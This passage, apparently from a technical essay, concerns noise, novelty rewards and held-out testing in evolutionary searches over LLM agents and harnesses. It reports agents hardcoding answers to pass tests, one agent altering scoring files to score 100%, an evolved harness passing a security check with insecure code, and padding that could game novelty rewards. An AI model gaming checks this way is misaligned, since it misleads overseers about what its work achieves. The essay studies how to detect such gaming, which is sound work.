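A prompt can also create pressure for unusual behaviour. The AlphaEvolve search for probes used a prompt that told the language model to produce "crazy" ideas, which may explain some of the odd programs late in the run.

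### Lucky candidates in the archive

A quality-diversity archive stores each candidate's measured fitness and behaviour, and chance can skew either measurement in the candidate's favour. If the behaviour measurement is skewed this way, the archive puts the candidate in the wrong cell.

Suppose cell 10 is the furthest cell on some scale that any candidate reliably reaches. During the search, 2,000 candidates have a true behaviour at the centre of that cell, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one cell width. The table shows how many of these candidates are placed in each of the next three cells. It also shows how far the stored fitness of each cell's occupant exceeds its true fitness, assuming that the candidates are equally good and that fitness measurements have their own random error.

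| Cell | Candidates that land there | Excess in stored fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 483 | 3.0 standard errors |
| 12 | 121 | 2.6 standard errors |
| 13 | 12 | 1.6 standard errors |

The grid now appears to contain three kinds of behaviour that no candidate reliably shows, each with an inflated score.

Manon Flageat and Antoine Cully named this setting "uncertain quality-diversity" in 2023. They propose retesting every solution in the archive many times and placing it by its average behaviour and fitness. Comparing this corrected archive with the original shows how many filled cells and how much of the fitness were due to luck.

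Correcting the archive only at the end lets the lucky candidates keep serving as parents during the search. A program could re-test an occupant whenever a newcomer challenges it, but most of the tests would then go to busy cells, while a cell at the edge of the grid may get a dozen visits in a whole search. Re-testing occupants chosen at random would cover the edge cells better.

Another option is to keep more than one candidate per cell. To stop the search from getting stuck, Pugh and colleagues tried a version of MAP-Elites with a second place in each cell, where a new candidate with lower fitness still had a 30% chance of being saved. With final position as the descriptor, this version made more progress than standard MAP-Elites in both hard mazes. If a candidate held the first place because noise had inflated its score, the second place would let a more accurately scored candidate leave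 descendants too, though it wouldn't remove the inflated one.

### Does novelty help when a language model writes the mutations?

Novelty search was developed when mutations were random. A language model's changes are already biased toward better solutions, so novelty may have a different value. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the same evolutionary search with 15 language models on eight tasks, including planning delivery-style routes, rewriting prompts, finding equations and packing bins. Each run lasted 30 generations, and the full study covered about 72,000 candidates.

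One study defined a candidate's novelty as its distance to the nearest earlier candidate. Average novelty explained 0.1% of the variation in final performance across 119 combinations of model and task. A model's ability to solve the task without evolution explained 10%, and the share of generations that produced a new best score explained 20%. The last figure is high partly by definition, because a run with many improvements tends to finish with a higher score.

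The study never used a novelty reward, so its result doesn't show that such a reward is useless. The search chose parents from the top 20% by fitness and kept only the fittest candidates in its pool. A novel candidate with a low score usually disappeared before it could have descendants, and in a deceptive maze the benefit of novelty comes from those descendants.

The compared models also differ in many other ways. Some of the weaker models moved between unrelated solutions, which gave them high novelty and poor results, while stronger ones tended to make small improvements to good solutions. These differences between models could hide a benefit from novelty within any one model. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues let a weaker model write some of the offspring, and performance fell, but changing the model changes much more than novelty.

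Their analysis of single generations gives a less negative picture. Generations with more novelty were slightly more likely to produce a new best score, but this depended on how widely the candidates were spread out. With each quantity measured in standard deviations, the estimated effect of one extra unit of novelty was

0.070 − 0.090 × spread

The effect of novelty on improvement is 0.16 when the search's spread is one standard deviation below average, and −0.02, or practically nothing, when it is one above. So novelty was associated with improvement when the search stayed in one region, but not when it was already scattered. These are correlations, though, and novelty on its own didn't predict improvement in the following generation.

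The descriptors may also have weakened the result. For route planning, Zhang and colleagues compared the roads that two routes used. A round trip through 60 cities can be written in 120 ways, because it can start at any city and run in either direction, and this measure correctly treats them all as the same route. For prompts, they compared text embeddings, which can change with the wording even if the prompt works the same. Rewording would then count as novelty, like B's random text.

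The 95% interval for the effect of average novelty on final performance is also fairly wide, from about −0.17 to 0.12 standard deviations, so novelty could modestly help or harm performance. A direct test would be to run the same model with and without a novelty reward and compare the winners on tasks that neither search had used.

### What the remedies still let through

Several remedies limit which differences can earn a reward. One is to reward novelty only when the answer is correct. This stops a search from filling up with unusual failures, but it would not have excluded B's answer or the padded answers that Chen and colleagues found, because those were correct. An answer that exploits a loophole in the answer check would score especially well, because it counts as correct and is also likely to be unusual.

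Rewarding only correct answers also removes the main advantage of novelty search, because a candidate halfway to a solution earns nothing. The reward can't guide the search until some candidates succeed.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, had to deal with this in another reinforcement learning experiment. Their 7-billion-parameter base model could solve hardly any of the logic puzzles they wanted to use, so they first trained it on correct solutions from a stronger model. They then froze a copy of this trained model as a reference and continued training with reinforcement learning. A correct solution earned a novelty bonus if the reference model assigned its text a low probability.

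A frozen reference always gives the same behaviour the same score, so even without an archive, a search gains nothing by leaving a behaviour and returning to it later.

The model solved 29 of 100 hard mathematics problems at least once in 32 attempts after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 36 with the bonus. Ordinary training had cut how often the model backtracked by about 80%, and the bonus brought it back close to its earlier level. None of this additional training used mathematics problems, so padding the puzzle solutions wouldn't explain the gain. But a difference of seven problems is small, and on two other mathematics benchmarks Maniparambil and colleagues compare the bonus-trained model only with the model before reinforcement learning.

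A frozen reference has its own weakness because its reward never runs out. Every candidate could adopt the same unlikely phrase and still receive the bonus. Random text also scores extremely well. If a program picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, their average surprise, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability the reference gives them, is at least ln(100,000), or about 11.5. If ordinary reasoning averages 0.5, replacing a tenth of a solution with random tokens would raise the average to at least 1.6, more than three times as high. Maniparambil and colleagues already use a classifier that labels parts of a solution by their purpose, including filler, so a rise in filler would be an easy warning sign to monitor.

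A competence threshold, which rewards novelty only above a minimum fitness, is less strict than requiring a correct answer. But A, B and C would all pass a threshold of 0.6, and if candidates above it are ranked only by novelty, B wins by a larger margin than before.

Candidates can also pass the accuracy threshold by luck. If the threshold is 60% and a candidate's true accuracy is 50%, it passes a test of 20 questions about 25% of the time and a test of 200 questions about 0.3% of the time. In a large population, a short test would therefore let in many candidates whose true accuracy is below the threshold, and the most unusual of them would then be selected because they earn the highest novelty reward.

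Tying the descriptor to the task is the most direct way to deal with irrelevant variation, and the maze results suggest that it makes a large difference. It doesn't deal with noise or faults in the measurement itself. For example, a robot that slips through a wall still reaches a new final position. Choosing the descriptor also takes knowledge the designers may not have, and Kistemaker and Whiteson concluded that finding a good one may be as hard as solving the original problem.

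Even a sensible descriptor can reward padding. For the GSM8K problems, the program could ignore all text after the final answer, but a model could then put irrelevant text before the answer. A better descriptor might record only the sequence of calculations, but a model could still get credit for a new method by adding 5 and then subtracting it.

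## Testing whether the winner has the intended capability

Even with these remedies, the winner of a search may score well without having the intended capability, so it still needs testing after the search ends. The table lists the six steps in order.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the finalists and the plan | Nothing by itself, but it stops people from changing the winner or the test once they have seen results | Any error already in the scores |
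| 2. Score them on fresh seeds | Luck | A good fit to the search tasks, and loopholes |
| 3. Run a held-out test | A good fit to the search tasks | Scoring flaws that the new tasks share |
| 4. Try a different task that needs the same capability | Tricks that work on only one benchmark | Flaws common to both benchmarks |
| 5. Compare with random search at equal cost | Gains that come from extra computing | Loopholes that both searches find |
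| 6. Inspect how the winner gets its score | Loopholes that leave a visible trace | Exploits that the reviewer doesn't recognise |

The winner's code and output are worth a quick look before the third step as well. If the designers find a loophole then, they can repair the scorer and search again without having used their held-out tasks.

### Freezing the finalists and the plan

Freezing a finalist means saving everything that affects its behaviour, such as its weights or code, prompts, settings and the version of any model it calls. The plan specifies the tests, the number of items in each, the rule for naming the winner, and how large a gain would count as a success.

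Without such a rule, people tend to report the best score reached during the search. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) criticises this practice in searches over agent harnesses (the prompts, tools and control code around a model). Researchers typically report the highest pass rate from many rounds, usually on one set of tasks with none held out, so the winner's curse inflates the reported gain.

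*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) used a stricter procedure to compare how well language models improve a harness. Each model could test its changes on 160 tasks. When its run ended, the experimenters froze the last version of its harness and scored it on 448 held-out tasks. Models tended to find a good harness early and make harmful changes later, and the held-out score reflected any damage left in the last version. The top model raised the held-out score from 29.7 to 46.3.

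The same harness would probably gain less on ordinary tasks from those benchmarks, because Huang and colleagues filled both sets with tasks on which better harnesses had scored higher in earlier trials. Selecting tasks this way helps to rank the models but exaggerates how much a typical user would benefit.

### Fresh seeds

The second step is to rerun the finalists and the starting candidate on the search tasks with new random seeds. If the winner's score drops, part of the original score was luck. If the score holds steady, the winner could still be exploiting a loophole or be overfitted to those particular tasks.

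A few seeds may not be enough to measure a gain reliably. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that practises tasks in rooms and then edits itself. The first test of one edit used eight seeds per task, and nearly all the variation in measured gain between tasks was noise from the seeds. The experimenters then designed a larger test, with 48 new seeds per task, and fixed the design before running it. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its episodes and the unedited one 41.6%, a gain of 3.6 percentage points with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.2.

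### How many held-out items

A held-out test, which uses new tasks of the same kind, can reverse the ranking of the candidates. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) compares several ways to evolve a harness for office-type work, averaging three runs of each. Meta-Harness, which rewrites the whole harness in each round, raised the score on the search tasks from 51.1 to 57.8, the best of five existing methods, but its held-out score was 38.0, the same as before the search. Another method, AHE, reached 55.0 on the search tasks and 47.3 on the held-out ones.

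The number of items needed depends on the margin of error that people can accept. For an accuracy p and a margin m at 95% confidence, it is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

With p = 0.5 and m = 0.02, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0004, or about 2,400 items. Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

| Margin | Items needed near 50% | Items needed near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | 35 |
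| 5 points | 384 | 138 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 864 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 3,457 |

The items have to be independent. Running 50 tasks with 48 seeds each also gives 2,400 results, but they are weak evidence about performance on other tasks. If the average solve rate is 50% and the rates for individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error is about 8.5 points, compared with 2 for 2,400 independent items. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* addresses this by using the task, rather than the episode, as the unit of analysis.

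Testing two systems on the same items requires fewer items, as it does during the search. If one system succeeds where the other fails on 20% of the items, about 1,900 shared items are enough to estimate the difference in their success rates to within 2 percentage points. With separate sets, each system would need about 4,800.

A small test makes it hard to show that a search winner has got worse, just as it makes it hard to show improvement. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for writing secure code. One search winner solved 35.0% of 60 held-out tasks, against 43.3% for the starting harness, which they call a regression. But the difference is only five tasks, and each score has a margin of error of up to 12 points. The result is good evidence that the search didn't produce a large gain, but only weak evidence that it made the harness worse.

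Testing on new tasks also doesn't guarantee that the judge is different. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) treats independence of the tasks and independence of the judge as separate. If the same language model grades both the search tasks and the held-out tasks, it can overrate the same style of answer in both, and the proxy gap won't show this.

### Choosing a winner uses up the test

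If the designers run ten finalists on the held-out test and keep the one with the highest score, the test becomes another round of selection, and the winner's score will tend to be too high (the winner's curse). If all ten have a true accuracy of 50% and any two of them differ on 20% of the items, the best score will on average be about 1 percentage point too high with 2,400 items and 3.4 points too high with 200. The designers therefore need to take the final figure from another set that played no part in the choice. Alternatively, they can choose the winner from the search scores and run only that candidate on the held-out test.

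The same thing happens more slowly when a team sees a disappointing held-out score, changes the search and tries again. The held-out results then influence which search the team keeps, even though nobody has trained on the held-out tasks.

Some searches can't get new questions for every decision. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked out how to reuse one set safely. They list three causes of false promotions, which are changes the search accepts although they don't improve the system. Picking the best of several candidates favours those that scored well by luck, and testing over many rounds makes it more likely that a change will pass by chance. Later candidates also adapt to earlier results on the same questions, which ordinary statistical corrections don't account for.

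Their method, REUSE, tells the model that proposes changes only which candidate it accepted, if any, and never the scores. The questions can then influence the search only through the list of past decisions. With eight candidates per round and five acceptances so far, there are about 2.3 trillion possible lists by round 100. REUSE divides its permitted error over all of them, so the evidence it demands grows as the search goes on. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is roughly

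√(2d · ln(2/δ) / n)

Here d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two systems succeeds, n is the number of questions, and δ is the error allowed for this one comparison. If n = 10,000, d = 0.2 and the total allowed error is 5%, the threshold is 1.7 points in the first round and 4.3 points in round 100 after five acceptances.

Sun and colleagues tested this on a search over programs that classify forest cover from map data. Up to 20.7% of promotions were false under the acceptance rules of existing systems, and none were under REUSE. The final program from REUSE scored within 0.04 points of the best alternative. The false promotions evidently did little harm to the final program, so the main benefit of REUSE was a more accurate record of what had helped.

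*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes a similar hidden audit that returns only "accept" or "reject". This slows the leak of information but doesn't stop it, because each answer gives the search a little information, which accumulates over many rounds. The final test should therefore return nothing to the search.

### A different task that needs the same capability

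Zhang and colleagues ran several tests of this kind on the coding agents from their Darwin Gödel Machine. In some they replaced the language model inside the agent, and in others they ran the agent on a benchmark that the search had not used.

| Test | First agent | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
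| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 |

The two tests with a new model show that the improvements don't depend on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in that search. They are weaker evidence that the agent didn't overfit to the tasks. Both used 200 SWE-bench tasks, the same number as the largest stage of the search, and if these were the same tasks, an agent that overfitted to them would keep its advantage with any model. The size of the gain also varies a lot. The first agent did no better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older model, so its simple tools may have limited the newer model, which left more room for improvement.

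Changing the benchmark is a stronger test. The agent evolved on SWE-bench gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, compared with 16.5 for the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. This is hard to explain if the search had mostly fitted particular SWE-bench tasks. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved nine more of 200 SWE-bench tasks than the starting agent, a gain of 4.5 points. If those two agents had different results on 15% of the tasks, the standard error of that gain would be 2.7 points, so it could be chance.

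Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains reflect general skill and not "overfitting or exploitation of benchmark-specific artifacts". For the agent evolved on SWE-bench, that seems right about artifacts specific to one benchmark, but the two benchmarks could share a weakness. Both give an agent a code repository and judge its work by running automated tests. If those tests are incomplete, a habit of writing code that passes them without solving the whole problem would raise the score on both.

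The changes themselves are reassuring because a human programmer might add them too. They include viewing files a few lines at a time, editing by replacing text instead of whole files, and comparing several attempts at a solution. But ruling out a shared flaw would require a test with a different kind of scoring, such as having experienced programmers review a random sample of the solutions without knowing which agent wrote them.

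### Random search at equal cost

An evolved winner can be better than its starting point even if evolution contributed nothing, because trying hundreds of variants and keeping the best can itself produce an improvement. A fair comparison should therefore give random search the same starting candidate, budget and rule for choosing a winner, and run both winners on the held-out test. In Metoyer's search over intrinsic rewards, the two methods had very different search scores but almost equal results in the final evaluation.

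One run of each method isn't enough to compare them, since either result could be luck. In *research loops*, a small study on his research page, Saponati (2026) repeated each condition ten times and found that some AI agents beat random search at improving a model's training. His curves show the best validation result so far, which is what each search was trying to improve, so a comparison on held-out data would also be useful.

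Equal cost should include what the winner uses on each task. Some of the best agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine make several attempts and pick one. Suppose the first agent had a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt, and could always recognise a correct solution. Three attempts would then solve

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

of the tasks without any evolution. Real tasks differ in difficulty and agents misjudge their own work, so the true figure would be lower. But the calculation shows how much of a gain could come from attempts alone, and giving the first agent the same number of attempts would measure it.

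A no-op control is a comparison that takes fewer resources. It runs a change that does nothing through the same evaluation, so any "gain" it shows is noise or a fault in the method. *Phantom Gains* (2026) recommends reporting every statistic with a no-op control and an interval, and using at least three training seeds. In one of its experiments, the third seed changed the finding.

### How the winner gets its score

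Inspection takes more work than any of the earlier tests, so automating it is appealing. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared three automatic checks in *EvilGenie*, using 154 hard programming problems. Coding agents could see some of the tests for each problem, and the environment gave them many chances to cheat. The first check used hidden tests, 30% of the original ones up to a maximum of ten. The second used a language model to judge the solution, and the third looked for changes to the test files. People then reviewed the flagged solutions.

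On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, nine solutions from three commercial agents passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Five of these contained hardcoded answers or a heuristic, a shortcut that works on many test cases but isn't a general solution. The other four were honest attempts that each failed a single hidden test. Three heuristic solutions from Claude Code passed both the visible and hidden tests. The hidden tests were a random part of the original set, so if that set lacked the difficult cases, the hidden tests did too.

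The best model judges made no mistakes on these problems, and Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added very little to them. But the evidence for the judges is limited because the comparison had only 12 real cases of cheating, and a judge that caught all 12 could still miss up to 22% of cases in the long run. Reviewers also read few of the solutions that no check had flagged, so an exploit that passed all three checks would probably have counted as honest work.

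The search for edited files made a different kind of error by flagging correct solutions. Google's Gemini CLI deleted or changed test files in several runs, but its solutions were correct, and the deletions appeared to be routine cleanup. An edited file is a good reason to rerun the solution against a clean copy of the tests, but it doesn't prove that the solution is wrong.

#### A perfect safety score

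Yu and colleagues found a more serious case by reading what a winner had written. Their harnesses had to complete missing code in real software projects so that it passed functional tests and blocked a known attack. In one variant of the search, the language model that proposed changes could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new harness that didn't lower the functional pass rate.

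This variant passed for both function and security on all 30 search tasks, whereas the starting harness had passed for both on 46.7% of them. Luck can't explain such a jump, since even a harness with a true success rate of 90% would pass all 30 tasks only about 4% of the time. But the researchers read the winner's output and found that the code wasn't secure.

Tampering can't explain the result either, because every evaluation ran in isolation and the system restored the scoring files after each round of changes. In a separate trial without these protections, the agent altered the scoring files and scored 100% on everything. In the protected run, it must have found code that passed the security check without having the property the check was meant to test for.

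Yu and colleagues conclude that acceptance decisions need held-out tasks. They report no held-out score for this variant, so it isn't clear that a held-out test would have been enough. If the winner had learned details of the 30 attacks, it would do worse on new ones. But if the security check accepts some kinds of insecure code in general, the winner could score well on new tasks too, and only inspection would reveal the problem.

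Inspecting evolved agents can also explain why they do no better on held-out tasks. On the same benchmark, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised the security score on the search tasks from 56.7% to 76.7%, but evolution left the score unchanged at 66.7% on 30 held-out tasks with familiar kinds of crash and at 46.7% on 30 with unfamiliar kinds. Inspection showed that several of the evolved agents assumed every task had the kind of bug common in the search set.

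#### Testing the inspector

A reviewer who finds no exploits may just be bad at finding them. To measure this, Yu and colleagues test the language model that reviews changes in their system. They make copies of five real harnesses and plant one change in each copy. Eleven kinds of change fit the search tasks too closely. Some are obvious, like a special rule for a named project, and others look like reasonable policies but suit only the search tasks. Four other kinds look suspicious but are harmless. These are included because a reviewer who rejects everything unusual would also reject good ideas.

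The reviewer sees the original and the altered copies in random order, three times each, for a total of 240 judgements. The design also requires testing the subtlest changes on held-out tasks to confirm that they harm generalization. Yu and colleagues report no detection rates, and planted exploits can only measure how well a reviewer finds the kinds of exploit that someone has thought of. Still, any team could use the same method to test its human reviewers.

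### What published searches report

In an October 2026 audit of 114 studies of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues checked how often researchers take steps like these. Ninety of the studies describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 90% tested the final system on something beyond the tasks that guided its development, but only 60% used tasks that had played no part in selection, and 22% repeated the whole process at least twice and tested the results. When a human reader coded a random sample, the last two figures fell to 45% and 14%.

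Claims about the search process had even less support. Twenty-six studies claimed that their system had become better at making improvements, but only four tested this directly. Those four gave the early and late versions of the improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compared the results.

The audit measures only what studies report. A study without a clean held-out test may still have found a real improvement, but readers have no good way to tell. Benchmark papers also leave out details. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluations. The eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models, which is needed to compare models at equal cost. One person did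 all the scoring, in a single pass.

A report on an evolutionary search should disclose at least:

- the number of complete runs, including failed ones, and the number of candidates in each
- the rule for choosing the winner, and whether the researchers fixed it before they saw the results
- the scores of the starting candidate and the winner on the search tasks, on fresh seeds and on held-out tasks, with intervals
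- the number of independent held-out tasks, and every earlier use of them
- who or what graded each test, and whether the same grader guided the search
- the cost of the search and of running the winner, with the result of random search at the same cost
- the loopholes that turned up, how people looked for them, and what they did with the affected candidates
- the winner's code or weights, with a full record of its output on the final test
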